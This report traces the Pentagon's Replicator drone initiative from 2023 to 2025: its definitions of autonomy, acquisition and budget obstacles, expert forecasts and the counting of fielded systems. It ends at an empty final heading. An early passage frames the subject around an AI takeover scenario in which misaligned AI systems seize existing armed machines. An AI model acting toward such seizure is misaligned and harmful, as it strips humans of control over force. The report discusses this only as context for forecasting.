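# The Pentagon's Replicator initiative and the pace of military automation before AGI

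## What it means to field autonomous weapons in large numbers

Replicator was a US Department of Defense initiative to equip American forces quickly with large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, such as drones and uncrewed boats. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 and set a goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months, according to the department's account of her speech. Two years later, the public record showed hundreds delivered and thousands more on contract, according to T.S. Allen, a former director of the effort, who spoke at the Brookings panel *Replicator and Beyond* (2025).

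Replicator is one piece of evidence about how many autonomous weapons human-run militaries will have built before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In a human-run military, people still decide what to buy and whom to attack. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend take lasting control from humans. The number of autonomous weapons matters to arguments about this scenario because such systems could try to seize armed machines that already existed. Any estimate depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon and when a military counts as having one.

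### Cheap enough to lose

A system is attritable if it is cheap enough that commanders accept losing it in use. The definition in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) is close to this: comparatively low cost, and a greater tolerance for loss. Neither version names a price. The vagueness caused some trouble inside the Pentagon. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, recall that at Replicator's first steering meeting one military service wanted a clear definition that would not conflict with its other modernisation plans. (Theirs is an insiders' history; Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter.)

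Attritable systems can be single-use or reusable. A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes, while a scout drone may fly missions for months.

Autonomous mass means using large numbers of these systems to offset an opponent's numbers. Hicks had China in mind, with its "more ships, more missiles, more forces". Combat power spread over a thousand cheap machines is harder to find and destroy than the same power in a few ships. It can also force the enemy to spend more on defense than the attack cost. If a defender fires a $1 million interceptor at a $50,000 drone, to use invented figures, the interceptor costs 20 times as much as the drone it destroys. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who advised Hicks's team from a Pentagon policy post, calls much the same idea "precise mass". Hicks did not think autonomous mass would be enough by itself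 to prevail against China, and Pentagon officials describe the cheap systems as a supplement to expensive ones.

### How much the machine does by itself

An autonomous system performs some or all of its task without continuous human control, so the label "autonomous" means little without specifying which part of the task it refers to.

Remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper, which the US flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, are at one end of the range of autonomy. A crew on the ground flies each aircraft and decides when to fire.

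In more autonomous systems, software takes over a function such as navigation or terminal guidance, but people still choose the target. A self-piloting ship, one of the Department of War's examples of what Replicator might buy, steers its own course. Terminal guidance guides a weapon through the last stretch of an attack. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile locks it onto a tank and fires, and the missile then follows the tank without further help. The Javelin dates from the 1990s, so this kind of autonomy is not new.

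The most autonomous weapons select their own targets. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried for more than four decades, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a human decision about that particular missile, once the crew has switched the gun on and set its criteria. Pentagon policy uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for such machines, which can select and engage targets after activation without further operator intervention. In September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a similar description. The Pentagon's directive does not forbid these weapons, but it requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

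The same definition covers both the Phalanx, which fires at fast objects heading for its own ship, and a drone that searches a wide area for vehicles and identifies which of them are military. The drone's task requires far harder judgements.

Collaborative autonomy is software that lets several uncrewed systems divide a task and coordinate with one another. A group of drones could do this while a person still approved every strike. The Congressional Research Service expects swarming, its term for such cooperation, to need further advances in AI or in networked communications.

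A count of "autonomous systems" is at best an upper limit on the number of weapons that choose their own targets, and the true number may be far lower. That number can also change over time, because a software update could give new functions to a drone that left the factory under close human control, provided its sensors and processor are good enough. Allen told the Brookings audience that Ukrainian forces released new drone software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically took months or years.

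### How the US military normally buys a weapon

A purchase starts with a requirement, a formal statement of something the forces need and lack. During Replicator's two years, these statements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, managed that system. A regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service might verify the same need in turn, passing a memo from one to the next. Hicks and Sherman say that validating needs and choosing systems to meet them normally takes one to two years.

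Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth scrapped the system in August 2025, as Replicator's deadline arrived. Under the new arrangement, the council ranks the forces' main operational problems each year and a separate board recommends money for promising solutions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The official briefing *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* dates the replacement from 15 January 2026.

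The next step is the budget request, which the deputy secretary of defense manages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on budgeting, the under secretary for policy leads the planning, the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation reviews the services' five-year spending plans, and the comptroller oversees turning the first year of those plans into a request. The process typically begins more than two years before the year in which the department will spend the money. The president usually sends the request to Congress in February, for a fiscal year that starts on 1 October.

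Only Congress can appropriate money, and the process takes a little under eight months when it runs on schedule. When Congress is late, as it often is, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely holds spending to the previous year's amounts and purposes. This makes new programmes difficult to fund. According to Hicks and Sherman, the Pentagon had operated under such laws for a total of nearly five years between 2011 and Replicator's launch.

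Officials who cannot wait for the next budget can ask for reprogramming, which moves money that Congress has already appropriated from one purpose to another. Larger moves need congressional approval. Many in the Pentagon would like more freedom, but Congress has reason to refuse because a department that can start programmes whenever it likes takes over part of the power to decide what taxpayers fund. Senate appropriators made that argument in July 2023, a month before Hicks's speech. They also noted that the committees approve most of the new programmes the department requests mid-year. Lawmakers were still sceptical in January 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* quotes their warning that rapid delivery of ineffective weapons "at exorbitant cost" would not help the people who have to fight with them.

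Once it has funding, a programme office in one of the services signs a contract, under that service's acquisition executive. The company builds the weapon and delivers it to the government. How long this takes depends on whether the design is finished and a production line exists. For a small drone already in production, it may take only months.

The service then has to train people and make room for the weapon in its units. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (September 2025) lists what may have to change before a new system is fully usable: doctrine, organisation, training, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. Some of this can happen quickly. Replicator's first deliveries came in spring 2024, and by early August Hicks had announced that the first units had finished training on the new equipment. Fielding comes last, when a unit has the system and is trained, supplied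 and able to use it.

The Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. These programmes include submarines and ballistic missiles, so the average is a poor guide to small drones. The Pentagon also has a faster route for prototypes and early production, and it intends programmes on that route to finish within five years.

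Replicator's schedule is better compared with the time the paperwork alone takes. The requirement takes one to two years and the budget then takes more than two, so if the steps run strictly in sequence, at least three years pass before anyone signs a contract. Hicks had promised the finished systems within two years. Her team could meet that schedule only by running steps in parallel and finding money in existing budgets.

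### The valley of death

Many promising weapons never get from a working prototype to production in quantity, a gap insiders call the "valley of death". Delay is part of the cause. A company can win research money and build something that works, then wait years for a service to write a requirement and for Congress to fund purchases. A large contractor can live on its other programmes in the meantime, but a start-up may run out of cash.

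Hicks and Sherman count several such valleys: between basic research and advanced development, between prototype and established programme, and between established programme and production at a useful scale. They concede that the valleys help by weeding out some weaker ideas, but complain that good products die there too and that established firms have an unfair advantage in getting across.

Slow procedure is only part of the explanation, because the Pentagon cannot rush a machine into mass production before it works. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the faster route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that some of the programmes it reviewed were finishing without anything fit to field.

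The Pentagon's best-known success at buying quickly fits this diagnosis. Robert Gates, defense secretary during the Iraq war, pushed through the purchase of tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, and GAO credited the result partly to the programme's use of proven technologies and commercially available products. The programme also had an almost unlimited budget and constant support from the top. A former manager of the programme thought most others could not hope for the same. Replicator had the support from the top but not the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) notes that analysts disagree about how much the past decade's reforms have helped ordinary purchases.

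### Five ways to count the same drones

In June 2026, GAO complained that the Pentagon often measures success by money spent rather than capability delivered. Counting machines is a better measure, but a single purchase yields at least five different counts.

| Count | What has happened | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Officials have chosen a system and decided to buy it | Money and a contract |
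| Contracted | The government has ordered units from a company | The machines |
| Produced | The factory has finished them | Government acceptance and shipment |
| Delivered | The military has received them | Trained operators, spare parts, working software |
| Fielded | A trained and supplied unit can use them | Replacements for those it loses |

The first number is usually the largest and the earliest available. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition. Because this figure is a plan, it belongs in the top row until the department places orders.

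Even careful readers can easily mistake one row for another. Allen said hundreds of drones had been delivered by the time he left in the early summer of 2025. The Congressional Research Service, citing the Brookings event, wrote that the department had fielded only hundreds by the summer deadline. The word "fielded" may overstate the result, since a delivered drone can sit in a crate. The figure may also be too low for the deadline, since drones were still coming off the assembly line when Allen left. Allen also described an Army brigade that was already using its new drones. Its commander rated them among his most lethal weapons, but his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

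A total can also mix different kinds of machine. In November 2026 the department announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). More than 24,000 were defences against drones, and about 1,300, or one in twenty, were attack drones.

None of the five counts gives the number of machines that exist at a given moment, because attritable systems get used up. An army at war can build a million loitering munitions in a year and have very few left by the end. In peacetime, it keeps nearly everything it buys until the batteries fail or the design becomes outdated.

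## The plan and the promise, June to October 2023

Replicator began in June 2023 as an idea in Kathleen Hicks's office. Joy Shanaberger, her senior adviser for innovation, recommended that the Pentagon's leaders make one big bet on a single kind of weapon, deliver it soon, and let the rest of the department learn from the example. Shanaberger first presented the idea as a "Trojan Horse", and it later became "The Thing". For a few weeks, she and Hicks worked on it largely alone.

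Most of what the public knows about those weeks comes from Hicks and Sherman, who helped design the plan and have a stake in its reputation. Their history is good evidence of what the planners wanted and feared, but weaker evidence that the plan was sound or that colleagues were as keen on it as they remember.

Hicks had already spent two years on broader reforms. In 2021, she and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin created a steering group, which identified more than 40 barriers to innovation and made senior officials responsible for fixing the worst of them. A narrower effort, the Competitive Advantage Pathfinder, started in April 2022. It removed obstacles for promising weapon programmes that were missing their budget or schedule targets, and Hicks and Sherman estimated that this brought them forward by two to four years on average. Shanaberger concluded that pushing a few specific programmes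 forward worked better than asking offices to reform their procedures.

### Armoured trucks, Predators and a tanker

The planners' favourite example of fast procurement was Robert Gates's purchase of mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs). Gates later recalled that no senior official, civilian or military, supported his proposal for a crash programme. He made it the department's highest-priority purchase the same day. Officials kept the requirements to a minimum and let production, testing and delivery overlap. Casualties among troops in MRAPs were about 75 percent lower than among those in Humvees.

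The former manager of the MRAP programme credited backing from the top for its success. Hicks could supply that backing, but not the almost unlimited budget the programme had. She also had no war to make delay look indefensible. The MRAP was a ready-made product that needed only a contract and a factory, while Replicator would depend on newer technology.

Gates had a harder time with drones. He wanted many more Predators and Reapers over Iraq and Afghanistan, and could not understand why Air Force leaders resisted making them a lasting part of their force. That resistance predated his tenure. In *DOD's Replicator Program*, his written testimony to Congress, Greenwalt (2023), an acquisition specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, traces the Predator back to the engineer Abe Karem. Karem developed its forerunner in a garage in the 1980s with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research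 agency. His company received no follow-on orders and went bankrupt, and the technology passed to General Atomics. The Pentagon also missed two targets that Greenwalt recalls from Congress's 2001 defense authorisation act, which called for a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015.

Hicks and her speechwriter, Sherman, had watched another case from inside the Pentagon. The Navy had planned a drone called UCLASS that would fly from aircraft carriers to scout and strike in heavily defended areas. In an earlier job there, Hicks saw the Navy lower the drone's requirements, reportedly under pressure from the Joint Staff. Almost three years later, Sherman wrote the budget testimony in which then defense secretary Ash Carter announced that the aircraft would become a refuelling tanker, now the MQ-25 Stingray.

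Two analysts whom Hicks and Sherman quote took UCLASS as proof that bureaucracies resist inventions that threaten the status quo. That explanation is a little too convenient for drone advocates, because it treats every cancelled drone as evidence of prejudice. Hicks and Sherman allow that the tanker may have been the wisest choice, but for their purposes the reason mattered less than the pattern. If the services had let drones languish for 30 years, a plan that depended on their enthusiasm would probably stall.

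### Why the plan took this shape

Uncrewed systems were one of several candidates for the big bet. Hicks had long thought that the department was neglecting them, and the US Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had recently told her how they might help. They topped the command's list of things to be accelerated by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Another motive was that Pentagon orders might help American competitors to DJI grow. The Chinese company had all but cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts. Austin approved the choice, and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed to run the effort with Hicks.

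The budget calendar strongly influenced the deadline. By the summer of 2023 the department had already sent Congress its request for fiscal 2024. The 2025 request was still open, and Hicks saw the five-year plan behind it as the administration's last major opportunity to put money into autonomy. Congress was more likely to fund this work if it saw real progress first. For the first of the two years, the planners therefore decided to rely on programmes that already had money or were in the 2024 request. They would include the second year in the 2025 request. Michael Horowitz's team knew the services' programmes and prototypes well, and his advice was especially influential in persuading the planners that enough systems were close to ready. The phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains" came from this analysis, which was only a first-order check.

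An 18-month schedule starting in August 2023 would end in February 2025, and a 24-month schedule in August 2025. Both dates fell after the next presidential inauguration, so Hicks might not be in office to deliver what she promised.

The planners put the cost at about $500 million a year for two years. Nobody gave an exact number of machines, but the budget limited what each could cost. If the whole $1 billion went on hardware, 2,000 systems (the fewest that "multiple thousands" can mean) would average $500,000 each, and 5,000 would average $200,000. The real averages would have to be lower, because the same money had to cover software and testing. That could buy a mixture of small drones and some larger ones with longer range. Officials still had to find the money, partly by taking it from other accounts.

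Hicks could have tried to set up a central office with its own funds. Gates had done something similar with a task force that bought surveillance aircraft for Iraq and Afghanistan. The appropriations committees disliked its irregular funding and kept pressing him to dissolve it. He changed its name and structure several times to placate them. In July 2023, Senate appropriators made clear that they would not welcome another such arrangement. They wanted the military services to run purchases and the department to use its existing powers.

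Hicks and Sherman say this suited them anyway, because they thought central offices like Gates's could get equipment to the front but brought little lasting change to the services' own buying offices. So the services would nominate the weapons, buy them and manage the contracts. DIU would bring people together to solve problems, without taking over the programmes.

A Pentagon programme manager normally needs agreement from testers, budget staff, requirements officials, information officers and others, and any one of them can stop a programme. In response to complaints about this, Hicks and Grady put these people's bosses in a steering group that the two of them would chair every quarter. Doug Beck, DIU's director and a former Apple executive, would chair a monthly working group to deal with whatever was stuck.

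Before the launch, Hicks got the department's senior leaders to agree to a charter for the steering group, which would work on one operational gap at a time, for 18 months. To qualify, a gap had to involve a key problem for the joint force, be closing too slowly, need a solution in less than one five-year planning cycle, and be one that commercial technology could help close. Hicks's team left the initiative's name and its first subject, drones, out of the charter that much of the Pentagon's leadership approved.

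The team also borrowed Amazon's method of writing the press release first and using it to constrain the product. The name "Replicator" came from this exercise. Sherman liked it because it reminded him of the machines in *Star Trek* that produce objects on demand.

Hicks deliberately announced the effort before choosing any weapons. She had seen officials delay or water down other leaders' ideas, so she told few people about the plan, and her staff sent the full speech to the service secretaries' offices only the evening before she gave it. Once the promise was public, it would be hard for anyone to bury. Hicks and Sherman compare this to the Soviet captain in *The Hunt for Red October*, who writes to his superiors that he is defecting so that his officers cannot change their minds. They also hoped that an early announcement would rally industry and worry Beijing.

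The method made it hard for companies to prepare, because they did not know what the Pentagon would buy. Hicks could not tell them, since nobody had decided. Greenwalt pointed out that manufacturers need contracts before they will invest in factories, workers and parts. Each month a company spent waiting left less of the two-year schedule for production.

### The case Hicks made in public

Hicks gave the launch speech on 28 August 2023 at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. The draft had grown so long that she saved most of the detail for a second speech on 6 September.

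The August speech was mostly about China. Joseph Clark (2023), in *Innovation Strategy to Counter China's Military Buildup*, reported for the Pentagon's news service that Hicks promised to counter China's numbers with "mass of our own". She added that the US had rarely relied on matching an opponent's numbers alone. Cheap autonomous systems would put fewer people in danger, and the military could update them faster than ships or fighter jets. The aim was to deter China by making its leaders consider the risks of aggression every morning and decide that "today is not the day".

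In September Hicks described what such systems might look like. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) lists solar-powered sensor pods drifting at sea, ground robots that scout ahead of troops or carry their supplies, and flocks of aircraft launched from ships, land or larger planes. She also imagined satellites launched scores at a time, until there were too many for an enemy to eliminate. These were illustrations, since the Pentagon had not yet chosen any systems. She said Replicator would not be a new programme or bureaucracy, and that she would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024.

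The satellites are an example of dispersal, which makes a force harder to destroy. Large numbers also help in attack. Greenwalt notes that a layered defense is much easier to build against dozens of incoming missiles than against thousands of targets arriving together.

The other half of the case is cost exchange, which the war in Ukraine illustrates. Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, puts the cost of a Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone at around $100,000. Ukrainian defenders often left these drones alone because shooting one down would use up a scarce medium-range missile. Suppose an interceptor costs *c* dollars and hits with probability *p*. The defender then spends *c*/*p* on average for each drone destroyed, and loses the exchange if that exceeds $100,000. An interceptor that hits half the time must therefore cost less than $50,000 for the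 defender to come out ahead.

This sum leaves out the damage that a drone does if nobody stops it. Greenwalt's rough prices are as little as a few hundred dollars for the drone and tens of millions for the equipment it puts at risk. If each drone costs $500, the target is worth $20 million, and only one drone in a thousand gets through, the attacker spends $500,000 to destroy something worth 40 times as much. When a drone is certain to hit a $20 million radar, even a $1 million interceptor costs far less than losing the radar. The defender's more serious problem arises if it runs out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

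It is less clear that the same arithmetic would favour the US near Taiwan. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars cannot cross hundreds of miles of ocean, and longer range costs more. At a House hearing in October 2023, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argued that China would be fighting close to home and could field targets more cheaply than the US could produce successful shots at them (House Armed Services Committee, *Can It Work?*, hearing transcript, 2024). If so, the cost exchange would favour China in a contest of numbers alone. Clark wanted the drones to give commanders new tactics that Chinese planners had not prepared for.

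Hicks had said something similar, promising to beat adversaries by "out-thinking, out-strategizing and out-maneuvering them", so Clark was partly attacking a position she did not hold. But her goal was a number of machines, which would not measure whether those machines gave anyone new tactics.

### What people expected to happen

Hicks's central forecast was her promise of multiple thousands of systems within two years. The Department of War reported that in August 2024 she gave the end of August 2025 as the outer limit. She also made looser predictions that are harder to check than the numerical promise. She predicted a repeatable method for buying other technologies, and The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense* quotes her predicting a change in the nature of defense itself.

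Reactions varied. Admiral John Aquilino, who led the Indo-Pacific Command, called Hicks's emphasis on speed encouraging. Analysts told the *South China Morning Post* that the programme was a significant move for a possible conflict in the Taiwan Strait. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board thought the goals "unimaginably fast" and long overdue. Within days, Chinese state television ran a segment featuring a hologram of Hicks. Over the following year, Hicks and Sherman saw Chinese commentators dismiss the plan as a fantasy.

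Outside experts gave more detailed forecasts at the House hearing on 19 October 2023. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired it, said he wanted Replicator to work but complained that about a tenth of its 18-month schedule had passed and his subcommittee still had no details.

Greenwalt was the most pessimistic. He predicted that Replicator would "undoubtedly fail" unless the department took it outside the normal rules for acquisition and budgeting. He based this on how long the ordinary steps take: two to three years for a requirement, three more for the budget, almost two for a competition between companies, and 18 to 24 months for the winner to build a production line. That adds up to roughly eight and a half to ten years, not counting the years a technology needs to mature. He also expected some services to put forward complex pet projects that were nowhere near ready, and others to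 hide programmes that were ready for fear of losing the money to another drone programme.

Hicks had chosen almost exactly the course that Greenwalt said would fail. She kept the services in charge and stayed within existing budgets because she thought Congress would block anything else and she wanted the ordinary system to learn. They disagreed about whether pressure from the top could make that system move fast enough.

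Replicator's success alone would not disprove Greenwalt's forecast. He told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon already had legal ways around its slow procedures, such as "other transactions", flexible contracts that officials can sign in as little as 30 days. If Replicator succeeded by using these, he could fairly say that it had gone outside the normal rules. A better test is whether the services' regular offices and budgets could field thousands of systems by August 2025.

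Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security was the strongest supporter among the witnesses. He called Replicator necessary and said the Pentagon should have done it a decade earlier. Major weapon programmes usually took more than a decade, but he thought the country could go much faster when it had to. He cited the mobilisation for the Second World War and the production of Covid vaccines, which passed 100 million doses a month by the end of 2021. Both are encouraging examples of what industry can do, but they came with an emergency and a lot of money, so they are weak evidence of what a deputy secretary could do with $500 million a year in peacetime.

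In written answers that Congress published with the hearing record, Scharre warned that officials might keep adding requirements to Replicator's systems until each was too expensive to buy in large numbers. He would count the program as a success if it produced imperfect machines that the military replaced after a few years.

Clark worried about getting the drones to work together once they arrived. Machines from different companies would need to communicate and work under one control system, and the Pentagon was not good at making the services' equipment work together. He also told the House Armed Services Committee that industry was not yet ready to produce at the pace Hicks wanted, because the department had bought so few uncrewed systems that companies had held back from investing. At one point he described DIU as the buyer of the vehicles, which was not the plan. His mistake, seven weeks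 after the launch, suggests that Hicks's two speeches had not made the design very clear, even to a specialist.

The witnesses disagreed when a member of the subcommittee asked whether the department could fully test thousands of drones for safety within two years. Clark said it could if it relied more on simulation and used live trials to check the simulations. Greenwalt said no, "plain and simple," at least with the kind of tests the Pentagon was used to. He wanted troops to receive basic versions early and report what needed fixing.

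Gallagher feared that without new funds for Replicator, the Pentagon would take money from long-range missiles, which he thought mattered more for defending Taiwan. Clark shared the concern but would have given up a handful of missiles to get the drones started. Scharre wanted the money to come from ground forces and short-range aircraft, which would be less useful in a war with China.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, asked what the witnesses would want to see in a year. Greenwalt wanted troops to have equipment and to be suggesting improvements already. Clark wanted more frequent prototype trials, because only one or two exercises a year would suggest Replicator was following the same course as earlier programmes. Scharre thought the hardest part would be learning how to use the machines, and wanted developers and troops to work closely together.

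Seth Moulton, a Democrat and former Marine officer, asked when Replicator would match what Ukraine could already do. He planned to ask the department for a chart comparing how fast it and Ukraine got new technology to their troops. Scharre replied that Replicator would not catch up on any timeline then planned, even if it met all its goals. Ukraine was regularly fielding tens of thousands of drones, and Hicks had not set out to do the same.

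## Choosing the systems and finding the money, September 2023 to January 2025

The Pentagon had not yet chosen any Replicator systems when the House subcommittee held its hearing in October 2023. It approved the first tranche, or group of systems selected together, about two months later, and troops had received the first deliveries by late May 2024. A programme on the ordinary path could easily have spent nine months waiting for an approved requirement. Funding was harder to speed up because so much of it depended on Congress.

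Hicks and Admiral Grady held the first meeting of their steering group on 28 September 2023. Hicks and Sherman recall that some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing anything, but several regional commands brought lists of systems they had already tried and offered to test more. Hicks also announced that Aditi Kumar, a Pentagon acquisition adviser, would become DIU's deputy director and help turn the unit into Replicator's "engine room". Staff there coordinated small teams across the department that met daily or weekly. The teams took any obstacle they could not remove to Beck's working group.

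Most of the dates below come from Hicks and Sherman, whose text misprints the year of the first meeting as 2025.

| Step | Date | Time since launch | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speech | 28 August 2023 | | |
| First steering-group meeting | 28 September 2023 | 1 month | 1 month |
| Hicks approves first tranche | Week before Christmas 2023 | Just under 4 months | 12 weeks |
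| Spend plan goes to Congress | February 2024 | 5 to 6 months | About 2 months |
| Congress appropriates fiscal 2024 money | March 2024 | About 7 months | About 1 month |
| Pentagon announces first tranche | 6 May 2024 | Just over 8 months | About 6 weeks |
| Hicks confirms first deliveries | By 23 May 2024 | Just under 9 months | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Hicks approves second tranche | Summer 2024 | 9 to 11 months | Up to 11 weeks |
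| Pentagon announces second tranche | 13 November 2024 | 14½ months | 3 to 5 months |
| Hicks leaves office | 20 January 2025 | Just under 17 months | About 2 months |

### Why the first choice took only 12 weeks

Replicator's staff matched systems to validated needs in 12 weeks, roughly four to nine times as fast as the usual one to two years.

They did it mainly by working on several steps at once. Officials from a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service confirmed the requirement together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office. Other staff meanwhile found out how many machines each factory could build and what each machine would cost. They also looked for gaps in the budget and for existing contracts that the Pentagon could use for new orders. Hicks distinguished this from building fighter jets before the design is finished, which she called "acquisition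 malpractice".

The selection was fast partly because the services nominated programmes they were already running, and some of the systems had come through earlier experiments. The first system the Pentagon named publicly was a loitering munition the Army already used. The 12 weeks therefore measure how fast the department could choose among existing products, and a weapon that still needed inventing would have taken much longer.

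Three Harvard master's students, Richard Haley, Michael Harteveldt and Ethan Kessler, studied what else had helped. Their study, which the Belfer Center published in September 2025, draws on 29 interviews with people from the Pentagon, Congress, industry and universities. They asked a standard set of questions but let the conversations go beyond it, and they promised not to attribute answers. They credit Replicator's speed to the deputy secretary's personal involvement, simpler requirements, a focus on products that were nearly ready, flexible budgeting and contracting, and leaders willing to take risks.

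This is the most systematic outside account of the process, but it has close ties to DIU. Seven of the people on the interview list worked or had worked there, and Harteveldt had spent a summer as special assistant to its deputy director. The students say they would have liked to speak to more ordinary members of the services and to companies that failed to win contracts, which are the groups most likely to have had complaints.

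The students also found that the requirements were simpler partly because DIU did the paperwork afterwards. Once the buying process was under way, DIU asked the Joint Staff to find requirements it had already validated that matched what Replicator was doing, because DIU needed these to get funding approved. The students say this is common in rapid purchases, but it is unclear how much the formal check improves a decision that officials have already made.

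DIU made new purchases through other transactions, the flexible contracts that Greenwalt had described to Congress. DIU publishes a short statement of a problem and gives companies about ten days to respond in five pages or fifteen slides. It invites the best to pitch in person, then negotiates a contract over two to three months. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production without a second competition.

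The average time for this process rose above six months in fiscal 2023 because DIU had more business than it expected, and the students report a shortage of officials who can negotiate these contracts well. A good prototype also doesn't always lead to an order. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counts 450 prototype awards between fiscal 2016 and 2023, and cites DIU's figure that 51 percent of completed prototypes went into production. DIU said in 2023 that its work had so far had a limited effect, partly because the department struggled to buy new technology in quantity.

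This record offers some support for both Hicks and Greenwalt. According to the students, DIU had no special legal powers for Replicator, so the existing rules did leave room to move faster, as Hicks had believed. But her team skipped the usual requirements process at the start and bought through contracts exempt from most procurement regulations. Greenwalt had said that Replicator would need to get outside the normal rules, and it had largely done so where it moved fastest.

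Nearly everyone involved names Hicks's attention as the main reason the programme kept to its schedule. She received written progress reports every week, and Shanaberger sat in on the monthly working group for her and briefed her afterwards. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, reports that senior officials said the programme was on schedule largely because of her. The students heard that the timetable would have been difficult, if not impossible, to meet without someone of her rank.

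Many of these witnesses had worked for Hicks, but the claim is plausible, because only she and the defense secretary outranked all the civilian officials who could hold up a programme. If it is right, the feat would be hard to repeat across the Pentagon. CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, describes the department as an enterprise of more than $800 billion (CNAS 2024). That is at least 1,600 times the $500 million a year that Replicator was meant to cost, and no deputy secretary could read weekly progress reports on that many programmes.

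### Where the money came from

Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that Replicator would cost about 0.5 percent of the defense budget, and she and Sherman repeat the figure in their history. It is much too high. Half a percent of an $800 billion budget is $4 billion, while Replicator's $500 million a year is about 0.06 percent. Even the full two-year cost of $1 billion is only about 0.125 percent of one year's budget. Someone may have misplaced a decimal point, since 0.05 percent would have been nearly right.

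Hicks's team planned the first year's funding assuming Congress would pass a fiscal 2024 budget close to the one its committees had already approved. Congress passed the budget in March 2024, six months late, which Hicks and Sherman call the second-longest delay to a defense appropriation in history.

In February 2024, when Congress had still not passed a budget, the department sent it a classified spend plan for the first tranche. At about the same time, the department asked to reprogram $300 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The chairs and senior minority members of four committees, two in each chamber, had to approve a request of that size. For purchases, approval was required above $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was lower. To avoid needing approval, officials would have had to spread the $300 million over at least 20 lines.

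Accounts differ on how Congress then provided the money. The students write that Congress approved the reprogramming. Hicks and Sherman say that appropriators cancelled the funds in the accounts the department had offered up, then put the money into the 2024 appropriations law for Replicator. That spared the department a slow review by all four committees. Hicks and Sherman's version is probably right, because they were closer to the negotiations and give more detail.

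The size of the first year's budget is also uncertain. Congress announced "more than $200,000,000", and Hicks and Sherman say that both sides deliberately published less than the real total. The Congressional Research Service lists the $200 million and the $300 million request as separate amounts, which add up to exactly the $500 million Hicks had planned. But if Congress included the requested money in the appropriation, adding the two figures counts some dollars twice. Even so, the students put Replicator's budget at roughly $500 million, and Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in April 2025 that the initiative had spent $500 million so far.

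Gallagher had feared that the Pentagon would take money from long-range missiles to pay for drones. Hicks promised him that it would not, and the department proposed to Congress that the money come from accounts where spending was behind schedule. After a classified briefing, Gallagher said Replicator was "moving in the right direction". The students found that the military services resisted most when they learned how much of the bill they would have to pay.

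DIU's funding rose from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in 2024, according to GAO. The Pentagon had not requested about $589 million of the 2024 total, which was for fielding technology. DIU could also choose whether to spend part of its budget on research, purchases or maintenance, whereas most defense money is restricted to one kind of use.

Hicks had expected this money because House appropriators had proposed a $1 billion fund for DIU in 2023. She considered using the fund for Replicator but did not say so in public, because that might have led Congress to reject it. Officials are not supposed to lobby for money outside the president's request, and Senate appropriators disliked funds that the Pentagon's central offices controlled.

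For the second tranche, Hicks began requiring sponsors to find the money for the systems they nominated, except for the software that would connect the machines. DIU paid for most of the initial calls for proposals. Hicks wanted the sponsors to feel that the systems were theirs, and they nominated more systems even under the new rule.

The 2025 budget request included the second $500 million, in classified lines. Robertson (2024), in *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*, reported that the Navy's budget deputy told reporters several times that his service's request contained money for Replicator. The Navy then issued a correction saying that he had confused it with other projects. The Air Force said it would spend nothing on Replicator that year, and the Army would not comment.

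Congress never passed regular appropriations for fiscal 2025, so the Pentagon spent a full year under a continuing resolution for the first time. The missing $500 million seems to have come from a reconciliation law in July 2025, less than eight weeks before Replicator's deadline. Reconciliation lets Congress pass spending by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations bills. The law had a $500 million line for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman believe was meant to fill the gap.

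### Delays from law, habit and choice

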